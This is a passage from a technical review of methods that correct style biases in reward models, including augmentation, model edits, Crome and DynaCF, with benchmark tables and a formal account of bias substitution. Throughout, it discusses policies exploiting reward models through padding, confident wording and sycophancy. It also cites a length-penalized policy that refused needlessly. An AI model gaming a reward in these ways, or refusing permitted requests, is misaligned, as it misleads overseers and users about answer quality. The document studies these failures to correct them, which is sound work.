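|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 44.9% | 45.2% | 33.7% |
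| Jargon | 47.5% | 21.7% | Just over 23% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | About 31% | 38.5% | Well below 61% |

For length and jargon, the pooled run did almost as well as the separate runs, though it had fewer pairs for each attribute. Vagueness improved less than in its separate run, possibly because it had half as many pairs. Miscalibration fell by 3.6 points for length, 15.1 for jargon and 17.9 for vagueness. The pooled run lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9% on average, while the separate runs left it essentially unchanged.

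Pooling has the advantage of producing one reward model with all three corrections, whereas separate runs produce three models with one correction each. The pooled run also used fewer rewrites than the three separate runs (1,500 versus 2,750), but only because it used fewer pairs per attribute. At 500 pairs each, separate runs would also need 1,500 rewrites.

The developer may need many more attempts if they check the rewrites. About a quarter of He and colleagues' attempts for RM-Mistral-7B passed, and at that rate 1,500 usable pairs would take roughly 5,800 attempts.

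Another option is to change several attributes in the same response, which could reveal whether, say, padding matters more inside a list. The cost depends on how many combinations the developer wants to cover. For seven attributes, at 500 rewrites per attribute or combination:

| Design | Rewrites |
|---|---|
| Each attribute alone | 3,500 |
| Each attribute alone and every pair of attributes | 14,000 |
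| Every possible combination | 63,500 |
| A random half of the attributes in each response | About 1,000 in total |

The random design needs fewer rewrites because each one provides information about several attributes. With 1,000 rewrites, each attribute appears in about 500 and each pair of attributes in about 250 or slightly fewer. But the rewriter has to make three or four changes at once, so unintended changes become more likely and harder to detect. The design also doesn't suit attributes such as hedging, for which the right label depends on the answer. Pooling rewrites that each change one attribute is safer for training. The developer can save combined rewrites for testing attributes that often occur together, such as length and lists.

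Results from editing reward models also suggest that several corrections can work together. Fein and colleagues removed the internal directions for length, hedging and an answer's position among the options. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when they removed the length direction alone, and was the same 69.3% when they removed all three. Training on new pairs changes more of the model than such an edit does, so combining corrections that way could lower accuracy more.

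### Choosing again for each dataset

An augmentation set stays fixed once the reward model has trained on it, but the attributes that matter can vary with the prompts. *BIASREDUCER*, by Liu, Miao and colleagues, chooses again for each new dataset. It prepares an edit to the reward model's final layer for each of its seven attributes. Each edit is as strong as possible without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than two points. When a new dataset arrives, the method

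1. measures how strongly the reward varies with each attribute across the new responses,
2. measures how much each prepared edit would change the scores, on average,
3. ranks the attributes on each measure and adds the two ranks together, and
4. applies the edit for the attribute with the lowest total, or combines up to four edits.

If length ranks first on one measure and second on the other, its total is 3. If confidence ranks third and first, its total is 4, so length gets priority. The method uses the responses and their scores but no preference labels.

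Liu, Miao and colleagues checked the ranking on 35 combinations of reward model and JudgeBiasBench category. The chosen edits included the most helpful one in 86% of cases, compared with 71% and 74% with either measure alone. Picking four of the seven edits at random would include it 57% of the time. Ranking with only 100 response pairs per category gave the same top choice as the full dataset in 89% of trials.

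The ranking addresses only the first of the four questions: it identifies attributes that influence the scores, but not whether people would approve of that influence. Its labels may also be inaccurate. For Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, sycophancy ranked first on the Hard comparisons of RM-Bench, even though those pairs differ by design in length and markdown, so the internal measure called "sycophancy" may partly track something else. The seven internal measures had an average correlation of only 0.55 with the text features they were meant to represent. A developer could use such a ranking to decide which attributes to audit first, then collect human votes on those.

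Liu, Miao and colleagues also tested ordinary fine-tuning on the original preference data mixed with rewrites that varied the attributes in their list. The table compares the average accuracy gains from this fine-tuning and from their edits across five reward models.

| Correction | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on attribute rewrites | +2.0 | +4.2 | +3.5 |
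| One edit per reward model, the same for every dataset | +6.6 | +10.1 | +1.0 |
| One edit, chosen for each dataset | +6.2 | +15.7 | +6.0 |
| Up to four edits, chosen for each dataset | +8.3 | +18.0 | +6.9 |

The average fine-tuning gain of 2.0 points on RM-Bench Hard came mostly from RM-Mistral-7B, which improved by 7.1 points. The other four models gained only 0.7 points on average, and InternLM2-7B fell from 58.3% to 57.4%. It improved slightly on chat and safety but fell from 66.8% to 63.8% on mathematics and from 24.9% to 23.1% on code. The same rewrites apparently helped on some kinds of prompt and hurt on others.

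This is a reason for caution about training on a standard list without an audit, but it doesn't show that the list was the problem, because fine-tuning and editing differ in many other ways. The two single-edit versions give a cleaner comparison because they draw on the same prepared edits. Choosing the edit for each dataset worked much better than using a fixed edit on Arena-StyleConflict and JudgeBiasBench, but slightly worse on RM-Bench Hard. For one model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, the fixed edit beat even the combined edits on two of the three benchmarks.

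Using the same attribute for every reward model was riskier. A sycophancy edit raised GRM-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy on RM-Bench Hard by 11.0 points but lowered RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on all three benchmarks.

A longer list of corrections also brings diminishing returns. Going from one edit to two raised the average gain on RM-Bench Hard from 6.2 to 8.3 points, while allowing up to six raised it only to 8.4. On Arena-StyleConflict, six edits did slightly worse than three. These benchmarks concentrate on cases where style misleads the reward model, so an overcorrected model can also score well on them.

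A fixed list therefore helps the developer decide what to audit, but they should choose the augmentation set separately for each reward model. A retrained reward model can't switch corrections between datasets as *BIASREDUCER* does. The closest equivalent is to add pairs only for the kinds of prompt where the audit found a problem, and to test the other kinds of prompt for harm.

### A decision table for the main attributes

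The table applies the four questions to an open reward model used for general chat. Its entries are starting points, and the developer's audit should override them. The table omits jargon and vagueness because the training results already support including both in the final set when an audit finds that the reward model overvalues them.

| Attribute | Does the score change? | More than is justified? | Can quality stay the same? | Can a policy exploit it? | Decision |
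|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Yes, up or down depending on the model and task | Often in chat; some newer models penalize length in mathematics | Yes for padding, no for useful detail | Yes, by adding words to any answer | Include padding, in the direction the audit finds |
| Markdown | Yes, most consistently for bold | Audits disagree about lists; bold needs votes from the intended readers | Yes, if only the symbols change | Yes, it fits almost any answer | Include bold if the audit finds a gap; include lists only for prompts where it finds one |
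| Tone | Little direct evidence | Unknown | Uncertain, since policies trained to be warm made more errors | Probably | Leave out unless the audit finds a clear gap |
| Hedging | Yes, usually downwards | Yes, the penalty applies even to wrong answers | No, the effect depends on whether the answer is right | Yes, by stating doubtful answers as fact | Include, with labels from an answer key |
| Stated confidence | Yes, usually upwards | Often, since high confidence can raise the score of a bad answer | No, for the same reason as hedging | Yes, by always claiming high confidence | Include in small batches, and stop if confidence becomes a worse guide to correctness |
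| Agreement | Yes, when the user suggests an answer | Yes for wrong suggestions; not in votes on agreeable wording | Yes for praise, no for endorsement | Yes, though reward models may cause only part of a policy's sycophancy | Vary the user's suggestion and keep the answers fixed; include praise only if the audit finds a gap |
| Refusal wording | Yes in most AI judges tested; reward models need their own test | Unknown; the safety policy sets the standard | Yes for apologies and moralizing, if the decision to refuse stays fixed | Probably | Audit first, then use balanced sets of four responses |

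## What happens to attributes left out

Every augmentation set leaves out some attributes, because the audit cleared them or because nobody thought of them. Correcting the reward model for the attributes in the set can still change how much a policy uses the others. The policy may use an omitted attribute as much as before, or less because it tends to occur with one that the training pairs varied. The policy may also use an omitted attribute more. For example, a policy that no longer earns reward for long answers may start to sound more certain. Bias substitution occurs when another bias grows in this way and the answers get no better.

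### Evidence from classifiers

Researchers first documented this problem in image classifiers. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov et al., 2023) used car photographs in which the background and a second object both correlate with the label. Correcting a classifier's reliance on one made it rely more on the other.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains part of this effect with a model in which a classifier adds up evidence from the real content and from each shortcut. Training on edited examples that randomize one shortcut removes that shortcut's weight and leaves the other weights unchanged. The classifier still does worse on some examples, because the removed shortcut had been offsetting another that pointed in the opposite direction.

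The same arithmetic applies to a reward model that adds up bonuses. Suppose it adds 0.5 points for better content, 0.6 for a list and 0.8 for greater length, and the developer removes only the list bonus.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Right answer's lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | Long prose | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Short prose | Long list | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Long prose | Short list | 0.7 | 1.3 |
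| Long list | Short prose | 1.9 | 1.3 |

In the first row, the reward model now picks the wrong answer, although its length bonus is the same as before. The worst case, in the second row, has improved. Alavi proves that in this simple model, covering more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst group of examples but can lower it on others.

Experiments with neural networks mostly fit this. In bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark, varying only the background lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Varying only the watermark lowered accuracy on images with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% when only the background varied, and to 85.8% when only the watermark varied. It reached 98.2% when the edits covered both.

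Accuracy fell much more when there were more shortcuts. Alavi added eight shortcuts to pictures of cats and dogs and covered four of them. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images in which only the other four were misleading, because learning to ignore some shortcuts had not taught the network to ignore the rest.

Augmentation for reward models usually mixes rewritten pairs with ordinary ones, which may weaken the effect. In simulations where Alavi edited only half of the training examples, the model still gave some weight to the shortcuts the edits covered, and 35% of the predicted losses occurred, compared with 98.4% when Alavi edited every example.

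Faulty rewrites make omitted shortcuts more harmful. In the bird experiment where the edits covered only the background, Alavi swapped in the wrong kind of bird in 5% of the edits but kept the old label. Accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, presumably because the bird now predicted the label less reliably than the watermark did. The classifier withstood a higher rate of these errors when the edits covered both the background and the watermark. A similar error in preference data would be a rewrite that accidentally makes the rejected answer better than the chosen one.

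Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that counterfactual data can also keep text classifiers from learning useful features that the edits left unchanged. If the edited words always determine the label, a model can predict it without using the other words. This is another reason to keep ordinary pairs in a reward model's training mixture.

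The usual way of building counterfactual pairs may strengthen the reward model's preference for omitted attributes. When the rewrite turns a rejected answer into a list, the model can lower its loss by shrinking its bonus for lists, but also by raising its bonus for anything else that chosen answers have more of, such as length. If chosen answers are longer in 60% of the original pairs and rewriting doesn't change the length of the rejected answers, chosen answers are also longer in 60% of the added pairs. The list bonus increases the loss on the added pairs, so they have a larger effect on training. Comparing two versions of the same answer avoids this, because omitted attributes are the same in both except for the rewriter's accidental changes.

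One result supports covering as many attributes as possible. Alavi trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using either all 12 available kinds of rewrite or a selection of them. Models trained on all 12 were 64.7% accurate on a test designed to defeat shortcuts, compared with 62.3% to 62.8% for models trained on selections. But none of those rewrites was meant to change the correct label, whereas changing a stylistic attribute that readers want can change which response they prefer.

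### How removing a length bonus can raise confidence

An omitted attribute can also change through the policy, because attributes are correlated among the answers the policy can write. Lamparth and colleagues show this with a case simple enough to work out by hand.

Let the reward be r = aL + bC + wQ, where L is length, C is stated confidence and Q is true quality, each in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. Assume that the three are jointly normal among the starting policy's answers, with correlation ρ between length and confidence, σ between length and quality, and zero between confidence and quality.

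For a normal distribution and a linear reward, the weighting by e^(r/β) that produces the ideal policy moves the averages without changing the spread. Each attribute's average moves by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. For confidence, this gives

average C = (b + ρa) / β.

Removing the length bonus sets a to zero, which leaves b/β. The changes in confidence and, by the same steps, in quality are

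change in C = −ρa / β, and change in Q = −σa / β.

With a = 1, the change in confidence is minus its covariance with length, divided by the KL coefficient β.

Suppose the reward model gives 0.1 points per standard deviation of length and 0.05 per standard deviation of confidence, and β is 0.2. Removing the length bonus shortens answers by 0.5 standard deviations. The effect on confidence depends on ρ.

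| Correlation between length and confidence | Average confidence before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| +0.3 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.15 |

If one standard deviation is 80 tokens for length and 10 percentage points for confidence, answers in the first row are 40 tokens shorter and 1.5 points more confident. In that row, the length bonus had kept confidence lower because longer answers tended to be less confident. The reward model's bonus for confidence is 0.05 in every row, both before and after the correction, so an audit of its preference for confidence would find no change.

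A negative correlation is plausible. Lamparth and colleagues cite research in which language models gave longer answers when uncertain because they hedged and elaborated more. Reward models also tend to penalize hedging, so a policy trained to write shorter answers may drop the hedges first.

### Classifying the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy optimized with the original reward model to one optimized with the corrected version. They check whether true quality changed and whether any unwanted attribute other than the targeted one changed.

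| True quality | No other unwanted attribute moves | Another unwanted attribute moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent outcome | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Movement in either direction counts. If a length correction also reduced flattery and improved the answers, it would appear in the table as a contaminated success, although most developers would welcome both changes. The direction in which each attribute moved is therefore worth recording along with the category.

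The category can also depend on the data used to fit the correction. A length correction fitted to human preferences may affect sycophancy differently from one fitted to an AI judge's preferences, even if both remove the measured length bias. A developer using augmentation makes a similar choice when deciding whose votes will label the pairs.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution in a real policy by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with Skywork-V2-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in the response and trained four policies at each setting.

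They then asked each policy 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA, which take free-form answers, and had it state the probability that its answer was right. They also tested each policy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on whether it abandoned right answers when a user questioned them.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
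| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Right answers abandoned when questioned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The stronger penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate. Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the damage. The damage wasn't visible in MMLU scores.

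Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful bias substitution, with confidence as the attribute that changed. But most of the harm came from lower accuracy. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points with the stronger penalty. The drop in accuracy accounts for 15 points of that increase, and the rise in confidence accounts for 4.

The experiment doesn't show why accuracy fell. The researchers didn't measure whether the penalized policies refused more questions, though they think this unlikely. They also didn't test whether the reward model gave these policies more reward for sounding confident, but they infer that it did from earlier findings about reward models.

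The size of the penalty also matters. Ordinary training had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because the researchers capped training responses at 256 tokens. The weaker penalty brought the average length slightly below its starting level, and its effects on confidence and accuracy could be due to chance. Clear damage appeared when the stronger penalty pushed answers well below their original length. A correction that stops near the right length may cause little substitution, although four runs are too few to rule substitution out.

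The formula in the previous example predicts the direction of these changes but not their size. If answer length had a standard deviation of 50 tokens, the formula would predict that the stronger penalty shortens the ideal policy's answers by 10,000 tokens at the β of 0.02 used here, which is impossible. Training also stopped after 600 steps, far short of the ideal policy.

Attributes other than confidence can also grow. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues (2025) in which a policy trained with a similar length penalty became too cautious and refused needlessly. Miao and colleagues illustrated the overcaution with examples but didn't measure it against an unpenalized policy.

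The evidence that augmentation causes bias substitution is indirect, because both experiments used a penalty instead of augmented pairs. A penalty leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts from the reward for every token, including those that carry useful detail. Augmentation retrains the reward model, which could strengthen or weaken its preference for confidence, and well-made pairs could teach it to keep rewarding useful detail.

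### Length and sycophancy

Lamparth and colleagues also tested whether sycophancy correlates with length. They used existing responses by eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They kept only posts in which other users had blamed the writer, which left 14,375 responses. An AI judge had labelled whether each response endorsed what the writer did.

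After adjustment for the model and the post, endorsing responses were 124.5 characters shorter than other responses (95% interval 109 to 140), perhaps because disagreement takes more explanation. If the same correlation holds among the answers a single policy could give, removing a length bonus would increase endorsement.

Siding with the writer had no reliable association with length under a second measure, which used the verdicts the models gave when asked separately for a simple ruling. The two measures agreed on only 72% of responses. The formula also needs the correlation among different answers by one policy to the same prompt, but each model here answered each post only once.

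Other evidence is mixed. In the penalty experiment, shortening answers did not significantly change how often policies abandoned correct answers, though the starting model already did so 65% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a study by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which a policy trained to exploit either a length bias or a sycophancy bias came to exploit the other more. In that case, correcting one bias might reduce both. A developer should measure the correlation between length and sycophancy in the policy they intend to train, since its sign may depend on the kind of sycophancy and on what makes the answers long.

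### Why a fixed test set can't detect substitution

A benchmark or audit can show that the reward model no longer favours length on a fixed set of responses, but a policy's behaviour also depends on which attributes occur together in its own answers.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that this can hide completely different outcomes. Their proof uses the same reward model, correction and test set for four different starting policies. The table adapts the proof to the earlier example, where the length bonus divided by β is 0.5.

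| Length and confidence (ρ) | Length and quality (σ) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | +0.25 | −0.10 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | Overcorrection |

Any score computed from the test set is the same in all four rows, because the test set doesn't change. Adding more responses or attributes, or even knowing each response's quality perfectly, wouldn't distinguish the outcomes. The developer can distinguish them by comparing policies, provided they measure both true quality and the other unwanted attributes.

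The proof relies on test responses that don't come from the starting policy. If they do, and the developer knows β, the developer can use an estimate that takes less compute. The developer weights each sampled answer by e^(r/β), rescales the weights within each prompt, and calculates the average confidence and quality under the old and new rewards. The estimate becomes unreliable when training would lead the policy to answers it currently almost never produces.

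A correction can also change the scale of the scores without changing how the reward model ranks any pair. If it halves every score difference, reinforcement learning proceeds as if β had doubled. The policy then changes less, which can look like a successful reduction in bias. Developers can check for this by comparing the spread of the scores before and after the correction. Best-of-N selection is unaffected because it uses only the ranking.

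Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published length corrections by having five reward models select the best of 64 answers from a small Llama model. One correction, described earlier, subtracts an estimate of the average reward at each length. The other, from Fein and colleagues, removes an internal length direction. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics and length-adjusted win rates on the AlpacaEval benchmark, which compare the answers chosen after each correction with those chosen before it.

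| Reward model | Win rate after subtraction | Win rate after removal | Accuracy, original | Accuracy after subtraction | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| Allen Institute Llama-8B | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
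| Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

Subtraction had almost eliminated the average correlation between length and reward across all prompts, but it produced worse choices for two of the five reward models on AlpacaEval. Removing the internal direction helped four of the five. For the Allen Institute's model, it moved the correlation among answers to the same prompt from −0.06 to −0.01, yet the win rate fell to 46.2%. So even a length measure that matches how best-of-N works can improve while the chosen answers get worse. The researchers tracked no other attributes in this test, so either substitution or overcorrection could explain the losses.

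Fixed benchmarks can still help to eliminate poor reward models before the more compute-intensive comparison of policies. Wen and colleagues (2025), as described by Lamparth and colleagues, trained ten reward models of varying quality and optimized policies against them. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the policies' results was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

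### What earlier studies of corrections measured

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting preference-trained models and found that none gave enough evidence to establish a successful correction. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the best-of-N test above. Another twelve reported better policies but didn't track enough other attributes to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate or measure the correction's effect on the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured the policy's stated confidence.

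Three of the twelve used some form of data augmentation. The method of Liu, Xiong and colleagues raised the length-adjusted win rate from 33.5% to 52.5% and shortened answers, but length was the only attribute they tracked. Kim and colleagues also tracked only length, the attribute they had targeted. Srivastava and colleagues measured refusals, and found that best-of-N selection with their reward model gave a refusal rate on harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points higher than selection with the uncorrected one.

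Bharadwaj and colleagues are not among the 30, but they also relied on fixed test sets to check their retrained reward models.

Balancing the training data so that length no longer predicts the winner is similar to augmentation, and it hurt performance in a test by Bu and colleagues (2025). The reward model's accuracy fell by 3.2 points, and an AI judge preferred the resulting policy in 25% of comparisons and rejected it in 45%. The policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 before reinforcement learning. Bu and colleagues didn't track other attributes, so this result too could be due to either substitution or overcorrection.

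### A procedure for checking omitted attributes

Most of the following steps adapt the advice of Lamparth and colleagues. The deliberate holding out of attributes is an untested addition.

1. Leave two or three audited attributes out of the training pairs. If the set varies padding, stated confidence and agreement with the user are good choices because they may be correlated with length. Add one attribute with no obvious link to the set for comparison.
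2. Train the corrected reward model, and train a control on the same number of ordinary pairs. The control shows which changes come from extra training alone.
3. Score the audit pairs for every attribute, including those held out, with the original, control and corrected reward models. Compare average score differences as well as skew rates.
4. Sample 64 answers to each prompt from the intended policy. Measure how the attributes correlate among answers to the same prompt, and use this to predict which held-out attributes will move.
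5. Have all three reward models choose the best answer from the same samples. Compare the chosen answers on length, confidence, sycophancy, the held-out attributes and correctness.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with a starting policy from a different model family.
7. If the results are good, run short reinforcement learning with the original and corrected reward models, and repeat the measurements. Rescale the scores first so that both have a similar spread.

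The prompts have to make each attribute measurable. Some should ask for a stated probability, and others should include a wrong suggestion from the user. Answers should be graded against an answer key where one exists, and otherwise by a judge that doesn't share the reward model's training data or instructions. The test needs free-form questions as well as multiple-choice ones, because the fall in accuracy didn't show up on MMLU, which is multiple-choice.

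Step 5 takes fairly little compute because the developer generates the answers once and reuses them for every reward model. Step 7 takes more because it needs several runs. With the stronger length penalty, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy ran from 29% to 52%, whereas the sampling error from 1,000 questions alone would give a margin of about 3 points either way. Most of the uncertainty came from differences between the four runs, so a single run could easily have misled the developer.

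If quality falls after training and a held-out attribute becomes more common, the developer can add pairs for that attribute and retrain. If quality falls and nothing else changes, the developer can try fewer pairs for the original attributes, and drop an attribute if no smaller number helps. If quality rises but a held-out attribute becomes more common, the developer has to decide whether to include it in the next round.

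The earlier attributes need to be checked again each time one is added. Lamparth and colleagues point out that correcting attributes one after another gives the same result as correcting them together only in simple cases, such as subtracting linear effects from a fixed reward. Retraining changes the reward model each time, so pairs that target confidence in a second round could bring back some of the length bias removed in the first. But correcting related attributes together may remove useful information that they share.

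Holding out different attributes in different runs gives a broader test. A developer who plans to vary six attributes could do three trial runs, each leaving out a different pair. If the held-out attributes stay stable in all three runs, the developer has some reason to expect that unlisted attributes will too. But the developer chose the six because they were already known, and unlisted attributes may have different correlations, so stable results rule out substitution only among the attributes measured.

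## Training against attributes nobody has listed

Nobody can hold out an attribute they haven't thought of. If the list of attributes can never be complete, perhaps training shouldn't depend on one. Several recent methods try to do without a list, although most still need one of some kind.

### Varying quality instead of style

Srivastava and colleagues leave style alone and rewrite answers along attributes of quality. Their method, Crome, has six steps:

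1. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a question and its two answers, names five attributes that matter for that question, and gives each a weight.
2. For each attribute, it lists five things that would raise or lower it.
3. For each attribute, it writes a worse version of the chosen answer and a better version of the rejected one. This gives ten rewrites per preference pair, and the better version wins each new pair.
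4. A language model checks that each rewrite changed only the intended attribute.
5. The researchers take pairs of answers from the original and rewritten data, attach an unrelated question, and label them as ties. In one example, two answers about the themes of a play appear under a question about computer communication standards.
6. An ordinary reward model scores all the new pairs, and the researchers keep those it gets wrong or is unsure about.

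The resulting dataset is about 3.5 times the size of the original 60,000 pairs. RRM, an earlier method, also pairs responses with unrelated prompts, but it doesn't vary individual attributes of quality.

For a tie, the loss depends on the score difference Δ between the two answers:

tie loss = −½ [ln σ(Δ) + ln σ(−Δ)].

When two answers are paired with a question that neither addresses, the loss is lowest, at 0.69, if their scores are equal. If a bonus for lists puts one answer 2 points ahead, the loss is 1.13, and training shrinks the gap. Nobody has to identify lists as the cause, because no difference between two off-topic answers should affect their scores.

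A reward model may learn something narrower from the ties than general indifference to style. Srivastava and colleagues explain that the ties teach it to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. But a policy's answers are mostly relevant, and the ties don't directly test whether the reward model still rewards bullet points too much in those answers.

### What the robustness tests show

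The researchers tested Crome on reWordBench, which changes prompts and answers in ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better. The table shows some of the differences in accuracy, in percentage points, between Crome and RRM reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. The pairwise model reads both answers and picks one, while the Bradley-Terry model scores each separately.

| Change | Pairwise model | Bradley-Terry model |
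|---|---|---|
| Swapped answer formats in arithmetic | +24.5 | +17.5 |
| Spaces around punctuation | +7.8 | +7.0 |
| Empty phrases added, such as "and true is true" | +7.5 | +4.0 |
| Typing errors | +6.4 | −4.2 |
| Paraphrase | +5.6 | +5.6 |
| Translation into Spanish and back | +3.3 | +2.4 |
| Four kinds of jailbreak prompt | +1.8 to +50.7 | −7.1 to +26.1 |
| Losing code appended to winning code, and the reverse | −31.1 | +0.6 |

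The pairwise model improved on 21 of the 23 changes, by 9.1 points on average. Over 60% of the total gain came from the jailbreak prompts, which try to get around safety training. Without them the average gain would be 4.2 points. Most of the changes, such as typing errors, are also ones a policy is unlikely to make to earn reward, and none varies hedging or tone.

A separate test of length used 761 RewardBench pairs in which the right answer was at least 100 tokens shorter. The pairwise Crome model was 83.2% accurate on these pairs, compared with 67.7% for RRM and 63.5% for an ordinary reward model. Its overall RewardBench accuracy was also higher, so it wasn't simply favouring short answers.

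The effect on a policy's answer length was much smaller. The researchers had each reward model label a policy's own answers, then trained the policy on the resulting pairs. The policy trained with Crome had the best length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval (59.9%, against 56.2% with RRM and 52.4% with the ordinary reward model), but its answers were only about 4% shorter than with the ordinary reward model.

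Srivastava and colleagues also compared different kinds of tie. The table again shows differences from RRM, for the pairwise model.

| Tied pairs | RewardBench | RewardBench, harder chat questions | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Any two answers, unrelated question | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| An answer and its paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| Chosen answer, and the rejected one rewritten to match its content | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
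| Unrelated questions and matched content | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

The pairs that vary quality account for most of the robustness. Adding ties with unrelated questions slightly lowered the reWordBench score but prevented a large loss on harder chat questions. Matched content did best on reWordBench, which makes sense because it compares two relevant answers that say the same thing in different styles. It doesn't need a list of style attributes either, but the rewriter has to match the content accurately, and the researchers found that the match was often imperfect.

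### The choice moves to the quality list

Crome removes the need to name style attributes in advance, but it relies on a language model to determine what counts as quality. Given a request for a table of two causes of global warming, Gemini listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. It made the chosen answer less concise by adding filler and repetition. The resulting pair trains the reward model against padding, just as a rewrite targeting a style attribute named in advance would.

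Choosing style attributes separately for each question helps because the same attribute can matter for one question and not for another. Format, for example, is part of quality when the user asks for a table but may be irrelevant in a conversation about a film. A developer using a fixed list of attributes can't make that distinction without separating the prompts by type.

The language model can also list a bias as an attribute of quality. For a logic question about a baby dressed in pink, both Gemini and Gemma listed confidence. If the rewriter treats confidence as assertive wording, it will make a rejected answer sound more certain and label the new version as the winner. For wrong answers, Fein and colleagues propose the opposite ranking, with the more hedged version preferred.

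The list also depends on which model writes it. On 50 questions, Gemini and Gemma agreed on about 3.5 to 3.7 of the five attributes. When Gemma both named the attributes and did the rewriting, the reward model's RewardBench accuracy was 85.2%, compared with 87.8% for Gemini and 82.5% for RRM.

In a 2025 version of their paper, Srivastava and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer a list of quality attributes. Under idealized assumptions, the error in the learned reward depends mainly on the number of quality attributes and only on the logarithm of the number of style attributes. With five quality attributes, going from 100 style attributes to 10,000 would add about 40% to the part of the error that comes from limited data.

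The proof assumes that a rewrite changes exactly one quality attribute and that changing quality never changes style. The second assumption often fails because a more complete answer is usually longer, and the researchers acknowledge that some style changes accompany changes in quality. They also say that whether the method works against entirely new kinds of bias remains an empirical question.

Srivastava and colleagues checked their rewrites for length and sycophancy. Length differences within the new pairs were closer to zero than in the original data, and better versions of rejected answers weren't more sycophantic. Both checks required naming an attribute, so neither would have caught a drift towards confident wording.

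In one experiment, researchers replaced Crome's quality attributes with emoji, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice, and average RewardBench accuracy fell by 4.6 points. This control appears to have treated the style attributes as if they were quality, with one version better than the other. It therefore doesn't show whether naming style attributes is harmful when the rewrites teach a reward model to ignore them.

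### Giving less weight to pairs that depend on style

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original pairs and changes how much the reward model learns from each. Before training, it uses fixed rules to make several altered versions of each chosen response, such as one without markdown. During training, the current reward model scores these versions too.

Let m be the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, and m_k the lead of altered version k. The pair's sensitivity s and weight w are

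s = average of |m − m_k| + μ × (share of versions that lose to the rejected response),

w = max(0.1, 1 − s),

where μ sets the penalty for a reversed preference. If a response leads by 1.2 points with markdown and 0.5 without, s is 0.7 and the pair gets 30% of its normal weight. If the lead falls only to 1.1, the pair keeps 90%.

The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench for two models trained on HelpSteer3, an open dataset of human preferences.

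| Base model | Training | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 |

Hard accuracy rose and Easy accuracy hardly changed, so there is no sign of the overcorrection that some length corrections caused on this benchmark. The gain on RewardBench 2 was 2.6 points for the smaller model and only 0.1 for the larger one. Training took 12% to 13% more compute.

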